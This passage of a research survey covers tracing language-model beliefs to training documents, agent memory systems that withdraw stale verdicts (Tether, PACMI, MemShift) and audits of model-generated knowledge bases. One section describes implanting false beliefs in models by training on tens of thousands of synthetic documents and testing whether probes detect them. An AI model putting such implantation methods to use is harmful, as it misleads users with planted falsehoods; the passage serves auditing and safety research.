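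Size is another obstacle, because for a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient has 8 billion numbers and the Hessian has the square of that. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a method called TrackStar to a model of this size. TrackStar compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and approximates the Hessian. It also scales all the gradients to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highest. The compressed gradients for the 365 million passages in the training data still took up 87 terabytes.

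### Stating a fact and influencing its prediction

Chang and colleagues searched these passages for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They measured whether each method found passages that state the fact, as judged by another model. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that searches by meaning:

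| Method | MRR for passages that state the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had over twice as much effect on the model. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, compared with only 0.52 for sentences already known to state the fact.

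Many of the influential passages make an answer more likely without stating it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage for this answer was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The top passage for a question about a Dutch poet's native language gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some results were noise, such as a podcast listing for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

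To check whether Shumye died in Addis Ababa, a reader needs a document that states it, but finding out why the model believes it requires the training documents that influenced its answer. If those documents are about other people with Ethiopian names, the model may have guessed from the name, and a correct answer is then weaker evidence that it knows anything about Shumye.

The influence test favours TrackStar, though, because one training step changes the loss by roughly the product of two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. A finished model may also have little left to learn from a passage that states a well-known fact, even if the passage mattered a great deal earlier in training. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

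The researchers also used TrackStar to examine wrong answers. For 28.5% of the 1,592 questions the model got wrong, the top ten passages included one that stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model answered "actor". For the other errors, the passages mostly matched part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was guessing.

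### Removing the documents and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the documents that a method has traced a belief to, retrain the model and check whether it still holds the belief. Removing text can make a model worse in general, so the test needs a control. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes one for a study of facts in Persian. The researchers remove every sentence that mentions both the subject and the object of a fact or, in a stricter version, every sentence that mentions the subject. For the control, they remove random sentences but keep all those that mention the subject or the object.

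Because retraining takes so much computing, Chang and colleagues used a single extra training step instead. Sindlinger and colleagues needed 1,730 GPU hours for small models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studied grammar, reports about 5,700 hours for its retraining. OLMo's training data are about 800 times larger than Sindlinger and colleagues' largest set, and its models are far bigger.

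Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, then removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact the model got right and trained a second model on the remaining text. If either part was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone. They counted a model as getting a fact right only if it ranked the correct answer first in three different phrasings. They tested 3,221 facts whose two parts appeared together at least ten times. The first model got 20.5% of them right, or about 660, and the second model's score was only 3.2 percentage points lower.

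The net change was small because the retrained model lost 261 of the facts but also got some right that the full model had missed. These gains came partly from removing wrong answers along with the facts. With few mentions of Warsaw left, for instance, the model is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The retrained model still got about 400 of the 660 known facts right. Some sentences probably escaped the filter because they used other names, and the model may have inferred some answers from related facts or from what is typical. Each model was trained only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

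The same test had a much larger effect on grammar. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy on that rule fell from 86% to 54%.

They then took the facts that the retrained model had lost, which should be the easiest to trace, and checked each influence method's ten highest-ranked sentences. On Wikipedia, at most 26% of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. With one method, 66% mentioned only one part, such as the fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23." An auditor who read only those sentences would often not find the fact.

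### Invented facts with known sources

Nobody can be sure which documents taught a model a real fact, so researchers invent facts and train a model on documents that state them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model about made-up functions that always return the same value. They could vary the number of documents about each function and see which methods still found those documents.

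Repetition made tracing harder. With one document per function, an influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources, but with 50 per function it found less than 10%. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues added documents in the same format as the question but about other functions, TRAK found almost none of the true sources. Keyword search did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

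They traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the gradients of the standard loss and of an alternative, the negative log-odds $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are related by

$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The standard loss weights a token by 0.01 if the model predicts it with 99% confidence, and by 0.8 if the model predicts it with 20% confidence. A model that has learned a fact confidently predicts the words that state it, so those words contribute almost nothing to the standard score. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds instead and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The share of sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

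The new loss, the log-odds, also did better in a removal test on real facts that a model answers correctly only after extra training, which *TRAK* (2023) calls "novel facts". When Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with the log-odds. Part of the gap between stating a fact and influencing its prediction may therefore come from how researchers calculate influence. But the extra training used a small set of documents, so the result may not carry over to a model's full training data.

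Removing training examples has also worked against planted errors. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers corrupted training examples, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each name and retrained the model. The false answers appeared less often when influence methods chose the examples to remove than when simpler methods did. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly predicted the effects of changing the data.

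Keyword search seems less effective when the true source has close imitations. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 made-up encyclopaedia articles and variants of them. Some variants kept the topic and much of the wording but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the questions, and some of the questions were disguised. The best of eleven text-search methods put a true source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A program trained on labelled examples to distinguish documents that support an answer from those that only look similar did so 52.2% of the time.

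### Implanting a false belief

The beliefs implanted by Slocum and colleagues are a harder test, because the documents contradict what the model learned in earlier training. To implant the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, they first wrote a description of a world in which it is true, with supporting details and consequences. They then used a language model to come up with types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and to write and revise about 40,000 documents. This cost about $80 per fact. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

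The researchers used three measures of how deeply the model held the belief. To test whether the belief generalized, they set tasks in which the claim matters but the question does not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery or estimating the bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually acted on the false temperature. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

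To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. This reduced its belief in the implanted claims only slightly, and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce it either. In one test, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B mentioned that 350 °F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F. It rarely revised a position it had taken early in its reasoning.

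To test how the models represented the claims internally, they used probes trained on labelled statements, unlike the unsupervised probes that use coherence to identify truth. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. It gave the same result for models that had received the claims only through instructions and held them loosely, so this result alone does not show a firm belief.

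A stricter test put 20 false and 20 true facts into one smaller model. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe specifically to separate false statements from true ones, then tested it on facts left out of its training. The result depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | No, in every case |
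| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour | No, in three cases out of five |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Yes |

Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. The probe also needed labels showing which implanted facts were false, and an auditor would not normally have those labels.

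### Which implants failed, and what passes a consistency check

Claims that contradicted basic science or history, such as the false law of gravity, were the least stable under scrutiny. The probability that the untrained model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how deeply the trained model would believe it. Beliefs usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed more.

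Other ways of implanting beliefs did worse. AlphaEdit, which changes selected parameters to replace one association with another, often implanted one consequence of a claim but not the rest. Making more edits did not reliably help. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a newer method that trains a model on synthetic documents with the false fact supplied in its instructions. This worked better than instructions alone, but in a debate the model still gave up the belief more easily than one implanted in the usual way.

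Slocum and colleagues' results suggest how majority voting and belief graphs would perform on these models, though they tested neither. A model that defends 450 °F in debate would probably give the same temperature in most samples. If REFLEX prompted it for reasons, it could give some from its training documents, such as a darker crust and faster rising. The solver would treat them as support and might reject a true belief about 350 °F to keep them. Falsehoods that clash with many of the model's other beliefs are the most likely to cause a contradiction, and they were also the hardest to implant.

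Models seem to learn a claim more readily from coherent documents. When Slocum and colleagues varied the training documents, consistency with the invented world and clear statements of the claim mattered much more than realism. Replacing made-up people and institutions with respected ones, or removing all signs of authority, made little difference, so the model did not noticeably give more weight to claims from better sources. Paraphrases of a single description were enough for the model to repeat the claim when asked, but it applied the claim widely only after training on many kinds of document.

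When the models were trained without the ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document, they brought up the implanted subject in answers to loosely related questions, a side effect that could help an auditor. Some could name the subject when asked what false claim they had recently learned. They named it about as often when asked for a *true* claim, so they had picked out the subject without detecting that the claim was false. Adding the web pages and the marker removed most of this effect.

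Searching the training data for "450 °F" would turn up thousands of textbooks, articles and recipes that agree with one another. Like the web pages that copied one original, these documents all came from one description, but their wording differs, so a search for shared text would not easily connect them. To discover their common source, an auditor would need a record of who added them to the training data and when.

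## Recording the reasons for a conclusion: truth maintenance and agent memory

If a program records its reasons as it reaches each conclusion, nobody has to reconstruct the provenance of its beliefs later. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists developed ways to use such records in programs that reasoned with explicit rules. In 2026, several research groups applied the same ideas to the memories of AI agents, where a language model has to extract the reasons from ordinary conversation.

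### Beliefs that are in or out

McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the method to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle's article *A Truth Maintenance System* followed in 1979. Doyle split a reasoning program into a problem solver, which draws conclusions, and a truth maintenance system, which records the reason for each conclusion and works out which statements to believe.

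The module stores every statement as a node, which is "in" if the program believes it and "out" if it doesn't. The program has no good reason to believe an out node, but it doesn't necessarily believe the opposite. Each inference becomes a justification with two lists of other nodes, an inlist and an outlist. The justification is valid if everything on the inlist is in and everything on the outlist is out. A node needs at least one valid justification to be in.

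For the pharmacy on Mill Street, the inlist would contain "the pharmacy belongs to Harbour" and "Harbour branches open on Sundays". The outlist might contain "the Mill Street shop is closed for repairs". The assistant can then conclude that the pharmacy opens on Sundays without first ruling out a closure for repairs, and it will drop the conclusion if it learns of one.

If Harbour ends Sunday opening, the statement about its branches goes out, and the program checks whether each belief that used it still has a valid justification. The belief about Mill Street's Sunday hours goes out, and so does a plan to collect a prescription there on Sunday. But if the owner had also photographed the opening hours on the door, the belief would have a second justification, and both it and the plan would stay in.

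Circular support makes this harder. Suppose the assistant inferred from the Sunday hours that its owner collects prescriptions on Sundays, and later used those Sunday visits as evidence that the pharmacy opens then. When Harbour changes its policy, each belief still has a justification that looks valid, because the other is in. A program that checked one node at a time would keep both forever. Doyle's system, unlike internal coherence maximization, therefore requires well-founded support, meaning a chain of reasons that does not pass through the conclusion itself.

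The system also handles contradictions. It traces them back to the beliefs it adopted by default, picks one as the culprit, and justifies something on that belief's outlist. If the owner finds the pharmacy shut on a Sunday, for example, the program might conclude that the shop is closed for repairs. This removes the contradiction, but Harbour may simply have changed its hours. (REFLEX, with its graph of a model's own beliefs, can pick the wrong culprit in the same way.)

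### Labels made of assumptions

Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so a program cannot easily compare two rival explanations. Johan de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed this limit by giving each belief a label that lists the sets of assumptions from which it follows. Each set must be free of known contradictions, and none may contain another. Together, the sets must cover all the consistent ways to derive the belief.

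When a new belief follows from two others, the program merges each set in one label with each set in the other, then removes the sets it doesn't need. In one of de Kleer's examples, $x + y = 1$ has the label {A,B}, {B,C,D}, and $x = 1$ has the label {A,C}, {D,E}. The program already knows that A, B and E contradict one another. It follows that $y = 0$, and there are four merged sets:

| From the first label | From the second label | Merged set | Result |
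|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B} | {A,C} | {A,B,C} | Kept |
| {A,B} | {D,E} | {A,B,D,E} | Removed, since it contains A, B and E |
| {B,C,D} | {A,C} | {A,B,C,D} | Removed, since it contains {A,B,C} |
| {B,C,D} | {D,E} | {B,C,D,E} | Kept |

To find out whether a belief would survive the loss of an assumption, the program checks whether any set in its label leaves that assumption out. Suppose the belief that Mill Street opens on Sundays depends on these assumptions:

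- A: the map service has Harbour's correct hours.
- B: Mill Street keeps the same hours as other Harbour branches.
- C: the neighbourhood directory has the correct hours for Mill Street.

The label is {A,B}, {C}. If the map service turns out to be unreliable, {C} remains and the belief survives.

Now suppose the directory took its hours from the map service. C is then derived from A alone rather than assumed, so its label is {A}. The belief about Mill Street now has the sets {A,B} and {A}, and the program removes {A,B} because it contains {A}. The belief's new label is {A}, so it loses its support if the map service is wrong, and the directory provides no independent support.

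This makes a label useful for judging convergence, as long as one doesn't just count the sets. A belief labelled {A,B}, {A,C} has two minimal sets, but losing A removes both. Sets with no common member are better evidence of separate routes to the belief, though their assumptions could still share an unrecorded cause.

Circular reasoning needs no special treatment here. If two beliefs support only each other, neither receives a set of assumptions, so both labels stay empty. Contradictions are also less disruptive, because the program records which assumptions conflict and never combines them, but can still work with each one separately.

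The main difficulty is the number of possible sets, since $n$ assumptions have $2^n$ combinations. De Kleer considered the system practical with 1,000 assumptions, because the program usually finds contradictions within small sets and can then ignore every larger set that contains them. Deleting a justification is very slow, so de Kleer recommended adding an extra assumption to any justification that might later fail, which lets the program withdraw the justification by ruling out that assumption.

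Both systems treat statements as symbols with no internal meaning. They work out what follows from the recorded justifications, but they can't tell whether a justification is wrong or missing. This mattered less in the 1980s, because the problem solver reported its inferences as it made them, but an AI agent's memory usually comes from conversations in which nobody lists the reasons.

### A revoked key

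*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that publish software, datasets and other objects. An agent should verify each object before publishing it, for example with a signature check or a security scan. These checks can be slow or expensive, so an agent saves work by remembering which objects have passed.

In one of their simulated histories, a library called grouse v2 uses a model called aspen v3, which someone signed with a key called onyx v4. The user states these relations in the first session, and all three objects pass verification. In session 23 the user mentions a security notice that onyx v4 has been revoked. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The agent finds a record that grouse v2 passed, which was true at the time, and publishes the library even though it would now fail verification.

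An object passes only if nothing is wrong with it and everything it rests on also passes:

$$\text{pass}(v) = \text{own}(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u} \text{pass}(u)$$

Here $\text{own}(v)$ is true if version $v$ has no fault of its own, and $u$ runs over the versions that $v$ directly depends on. Revoking onyx v4 therefore makes aspen v3 fail, which makes grouse v2 fail.

The agent misses this because for each request it sees only the ten or so records that a search retrieves. A request about grouse retrieves records about grouse, and the notice mentions only onyx. Some memory systems retire an old fact when a new one contradicts it, but "onyx v4 has been revoked" doesn't contradict "grouse v2 passed verification".

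A more capable model could not solve this by reasoning harder. Two memories could be identical except that one contains the revocation. If the search returns the same records from both, and none of them concerns the key, the agent will make the same decision in both cases. It should publish the library only if the key is still valid, so its decision will be wrong in one of them. The only safe option is to verify again, which the memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

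### How Tether records and withdraws verdicts

Wang and colleagues' solution, Tether, records the links between a verdict and what it rests on when the agent reaches the verdict. This information is usually at hand when the agent verifies an object, but it is long out of view when the key fails months later.

After each session, a language model called the writer receives the conversation and about ten retrieved records, and updates the memory. Each verdict has its own record, with the object, its exact version and a value of true, false or null (not established). Tether adds a field called "derived_from" that lists the exact versions the verdict depends on, which for grouse v2 is aspen v3. The writer's instructions allow it to record a pass only if the verification tool returned one.

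Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store. It treats a version as suspect if that version's verdict is false or null, or if the store contains a reference to a newer version of the same object. If a passing verdict depends on a suspect version, directly or through other objects, the program shows it to the agent as null, and the agent verifies the object again.

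This search takes about 0.07 milliseconds and needs no language model. The agent never sees the links, and Tether doesn't save the withdrawn values. Wang and colleagues tried storing them permanently, which raised the share of affected objects published from 0.3% to 2.0%. The writer began to read values that appeared in no conversation and left more failed objects marked as passing. Showing the agent the records behind each verdict, instead of withdrawing the verdict, raised the share to 2.6%.

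### What the links changed

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of long histories about software, research data and manufacturing. It places failures several sessions, and often several links, away from the objects they affect. The main test had 60 histories and 720 requests to publish a total of 2,903 objects. Every memory system received the same conversations, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was both the writer and the agent.

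The plain fact memory in the table is Tether without the links. "Affected" objects are those that fail because of something they rest on:

| Memory | Affected objects published | Objects with their own fault published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, verify everything | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain fact memory | 61.9% | 1.2% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 16.7% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.8% | 0.86 |
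| Graphiti | 8.7% | 6.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.63 |

With plain facts, the agent published 844 of the 1,364 affected objects, compared with four for Tether. Its error rate rose from 55% when the failure was one link away to 71% at three or more links. When the retrieved records contained nothing about the failure and the agent relied on memory, it published 645 of 657 affected objects. When the records did contain something about the failure, the agent still published 199 of 318, so retrieving the right record is often not enough.

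Tether used 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Simpler methods could match its safety only by doing more work. One that discarded every earlier passing verdict whenever anything failed was just as safe for affected objects but took 32% more checks than Tether. With a plain fact memory, 25% of affected objects remained published even when the memory's writer and the agent could access the entire store.

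Most of the safety seen with A-Mem and Graphiti, two existing memory systems, came from the agent continuing to verify objects even though it had a memory. When Wang and colleagues told the agent to trust its memory in a smaller test, it published 37% of affected objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether.

Tether also withdraws some verdicts unnecessarily. About 9.6% of the passing records for objects that were still sound became null, all because of the rule about newer versions. A fresh check does not clear this warning, so the agent has to repeat the check whenever it needs the object.

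### When links are missing

In the main test, users stated what an object rested on in the same message that asked the agent to verify it. Tether's writer recorded 99.8% of the links. Another set of histories separated the two kinds of information:

| When the user stated the relations | Links recorded | Affected objects published |
|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
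| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The losses came from the same limited view that caused the original problem. When the relation was stated earlier, the writer recorded all 274 links whose relation was among the retrieved records and none of the 52 whose relation was not. When the relation was stated later, the writer often stored it as a separate fact without adding it to the existing verdict.

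The agent published one of 370 affected objects when the full chain was on record, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. When Wang and colleagues gave Tether the correct links, the share of affected objects published across these histories fell from 9.1% to 0.2%.

Longer chains are more fragile because a single missing link breaks them. If each link is missing with probability $p$, a chain of $d$ links is incomplete with probability $1-(1-p)^d$. When one link in ten is missing, this probability is 10% for a chain of one link and 27% for a chain of three. In a test that removed links at random, the agent's rate of publishing affected objects was close to the plain memory's rate multiplied by this probability.

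Weaker models made poorer records. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as writer and agent, Tether only reduced the share of affected objects that were published from 78% to 30%. About half of these errors involved a missing link, and the rest involved a failure that the writer had not recorded. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the share fell from 20% to 0.6%.

These histories are all synthetic and state every relation explicitly. Links that a writer would have to infer are probably harder to capture. Wang and colleagues recommend verifying everything when the links may be incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

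### PACMI: good links in a small memory

Yiqi Wang, who led the work on Tether, also led a study that avoids the problem of extracting links by supplying them through annotation (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in *PACMI*). Its results therefore show what a system can do once it has the links.

PACMI gives each record one of four states. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the record of the Sydney address becomes "superseded". Beliefs based on that record, such as which restaurants are nearby, become "needs verification". Past decisions that used those beliefs become "historical only", and unrelated records stay "active". PACMI keeps the old text because the user may later ask where they used to live.

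The test had 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one about the past, and one that wrongly assumed the old fact was still true. PACMI made three errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative, a system modelled on A-Mem. Most of this advantage came from a separate step that looks for outdated assumptions in the question. Without that step, PACMI made 50 errors instead of three on the 100 questions with a false assumption.

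Following the links from a changed record to the records that depend on it made much less difference. When Wang and colleagues switched off this cascade, errors rose from 3 to 11. If the cascade had no effect, a split this uneven would still occur about 5.7% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant. Without the cascade, however, the memory states themselves were wrong in every case.

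This doesn't contradict the results for Tether. Each PACMI case had only six old memories, and the model usually saw five records at a time, including the new evidence in 98.7% of cases, so it could often work out the consequences itself. The cascade should matter more when the failure and the request are far apart in a large store, but the PACMI test can't confirm this.

The test did show the danger of overwriting old records. A system that rewrote memories in place correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, while PACMI correctly answered all of them.

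### Detecting a stale belief and repairing it

Tether can leave the repair to a verification tool that always gives the right answer. No such tool exists for many derived beliefs, so a language model has to work out the new value itself. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps separately.

In one of their examples, an assistant derives a list of a person's important contacts from the calendar. The person defines "important" as having at least a certain number of one-off meetings within a certain number of days. A change to a meeting can make the list wrong, and so can a new definition of "important", even if the calendar stays the same.

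Let $m$ be the share of changed beliefs that the memory fails to flag, $r$ the share of flagged beliefs that it repairs correctly, and $a$ the share of unflagged ones that are nevertheless right. The share that ends up correct is

$$(1-m)\,r + m\,a$$

If a memory goes from flagging nothing to flagging everything, the result changes from $a$ to $r$. Detection is therefore worth $r-a$. The table shows what this meant for beliefs that depend on a personal definition, after that definition changed. The model was Qwen3.5-9B:

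| Method of working out new values | Correct without detection ($a$) | Correct after detection and repair ($r$) | Value of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model | 7.5% | 6.7% | −0.8 points |
| An exact calculation | 61.8% | 100.0% | +38.2 points |

The exact calculation gets so many right without detection because the memory still derives new values when new records arrive. With the language model alone, detecting almost every change was no better than detecting none. A test that scored only the final answers would rate these two memories about the same, though one needs better detection and the other needs better repair.

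The repair problem mostly affected beliefs that combine many records. For simpler facts, such as a contact's employer, Qwen3.5-9B repaired values almost as well as the exact calculation. None of the four open models that Xu and colleagues tested got more than 25% of the changed definition-based values right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% right when it could read every relevant record, which took up to 44,357 tokens per repair, but only 50.0% when it was given a selection of records. Having a model write a small program for each definition, then running it on the records, also closed much of the gap with the exact calculation.

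MemShift also shows a limit of dependency links. One version of the memory tracked only the records the language model had cited when deriving a belief. It missed 16.9% of the beliefs that changed after ordinary record updates and 32.4% of those that changed after a change of definition. Most of these misses involved records that became relevant later. For example, new meetings could put Dana on the list of important contacts even if no record cited for the old list mentions Dana.

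Such a belief depends on the meetings in the calendar and on there being no other qualifying contacts. Doyle's outlist can represent an absence, but someone has to specify which one. The memory could instead track every change to the calendar, and Xu and colleagues tested a version that did this for each source. It missed almost none of the beliefs that had changed, but it also flagged more than 99% of those that had not, so in practice it refreshed almost every belief.

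### Complete links, honest records and notice of a failure

Following links is much easier than making sure they are complete and correct. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that checks whether each new statement in a conversation still has support. Given the true dependencies, the program found every affected statement in two tests, including indirect dependents, and each search took less than a microsecond. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), another study of agent memory, warns that wrong judgements about dependencies can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions. In the main Tether test, false links led only to extra checks, while missing links let the agent publish failing objects.

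The links must also describe what really supports a belief. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that influenced it. A false memory can cause an agent to act without giving it a good reason. An accurate record would show that influence without presenting it as evidence. It would also identify the type of source correctly, because a rule that limits confidence by source type fails if the agent records its own guess as a document.

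A language model that writes its own record can make such mistakes without any intent to deceive. Tether's rule that only the verification tool can supply a pass is a sensible safeguard because it takes one important judgement away from the model. Someone could still alter the record afterwards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that few descriptions of the systems they surveyed include any way to reveal tampering, and that none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the full chain of provenance.

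Even a complete and accurate record of reasons helps only once the program learns that something it relied on has failed, and often nobody tells it so directly. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later observation makes an old memory invalid without explicitly contradicting it. To handle such cases, *TRACE* (2026) uses one component to propose many pairs of old and new statements that might conflict, and another to check whether the new statement rules out relying on the old one. For example, a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination, but a conversation about train travel leaves an existing itinerary valid. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds that a memory should keep a list of failed checks so that later revisions have to address them.

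Tether's results on real security notices show how much this step matters. Wang, Wu and colleagues replayed 24 notices about software written in the Go language. When the user forwarded a notice and asked the agent to recheck the affected versions, the writer recorded a failure for all 12 such notices. When the user only mentioned the notice while asking for something else, the writer recorded a failure for one of 12. The agent still published none of the software that depended on the affected versions, but only because of the cautious rule about newer versions. Without that rule, it published 54% of that software.

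An agent can also discover a failure through its own checks, and Tether then withdraws the dependent verdicts in the same way.

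## GPTKB and LLMPEDIA: measuring how much of what a model states is true

A verification tool like Tether's cannot check most of what a language model states, but researchers can estimate how much of it is true. They collect a very large number of the model's statements, draw a sample and compare it with outside evidence, much as the tester phoned a sample of pharmacies.

### Reading out a model's beliefs

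A test with fixed questions covers only what its authors thought to ask. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, let the model lead the way instead. They started from one entity, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a web of linked documents in 1945:

1. Ask the model for facts about the entity as triples, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
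2. Have the model pick out the named entities among the objects, such as MIT.
3. Put any new ones in a queue.
4. Take the next entity from the queue and start again.

The crawl reached Alan Turing in two hops and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues consider the choice of seed unimportant, because any well-connected entity soon leads to the others. The method's second step matters more, because without it early versions drifted into translations and stray phrases. The prompt also tells the model to list more facts about better-known entities, because without that instruction it listed about as many for Einstein as for anyone else. After the crawl, a program merges relation names with the same meaning, such as "instanceOf" and "isA".

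With OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, this took 27 hours and produced 101 million triples. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated it with the stronger GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. That run took 18 days, cost $14,136 in fees, and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. More than half of those entities are missing from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia.

Even 100 million triples are only a sample of what the model would state. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, it returned about 21 triples in 52 runs and about 38 triples in another 32 runs. Any two of the shorter lists shared about two thirds of their triples, counting only identical wording. A fact missing from the database may therefore be one the model would have stated in another run.

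### Three quarters true

Hu and colleagues estimated the accuracy of GPTKB v1.5 from 1,000 random triples. For each one, a program searched the web for the subject and object together and passed the top results to another language model, which judged whether they supported the triple. It judged 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. They also assessed 100 triples by hand and found 75% correct and 14% incorrect. They could not judge the rest, mostly because part of the triple made no sense.

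GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) analyze GPTKB v1.5 and conclude that the model's factual accuracy is lower than such tests suggest. The comparison is loose, since MMLU supplies the options, while in the GPTKB crawl the model has to generate everything itself.

Some of the errors also come from the crawl, not the model. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not confirm. In 32, the object was wrong, usually something closely related to the right answer. In nine, the subject was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The other nine had a predicate that made little sense, probably because the program had merged two different relations. For example, the database gives the television series *Connections* a "method" called tt0078588, which is its ID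 in a film database. If the same proportion holds across the 24.5% of triples that the judge did not mark as true, bad merging accounts for about 4 of those percentage points.

### Marriages stored in one direction

If Ann is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Ann, but only 16% of the spouse triples in GPTKB v1.5 have a matching triple in the other direction. In the GPT-4o-mini version, about 2.5% did (8,000 out of 318,000).

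The model might be able to state the missing half but have listed other facts about Ben instead. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, gave no name in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest. So incomplete lists explain only a little of the gap. Earlier research found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and Hu and colleagues see the same weakness here. This could happen if the training data contain many pages about a famous person that name the spouse, but few about the spouse.

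(Part of the gap is a matter of names. At least 2% of the entities are duplicates under another name. The wife of the title character in the musical *Hamilton* also turns up later as the historical person.)

A fact stored in only one direction doesn't contradict anything, so a solver like the one in REFLEX would have nothing to repair. Asking the model for the other direction tests its consistency. If the model's answers are that Ann's husband is Ben and that Ben's wife is Carol, one answer is probably wrong, or at least out of date. Finding such a conflict requires no gold labels, but deciding which answer to drop usually does.

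### One audit, two percentages

*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) describes an encyclopaedia that language models wrote from memory, without web search. The crawl works as in GPTKB, except that the model writes a whole article about each subject and the links in the article supply the next subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and DeepSeek and Llama models wrote about 120,000 each. The September 2026 paper presents the website, which shows visitors the verdict on each claim in the audited articles.

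The audit comes from a companion methods paper, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* (2026). A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracts up to ten single-fact claims from an article. A program then retrieves evidence using only the name of the subject, so the article's contents cannot bias the search towards pages that agree with it. GPT-4.1 nano labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecidable from that evidence. It may label a claim refuted only if the evidence contradicts it. For example, if an article dates a school to 1920, the claim is refuted if Wikipedia gives 1850 and undecidable if Wikipedia gives no date.

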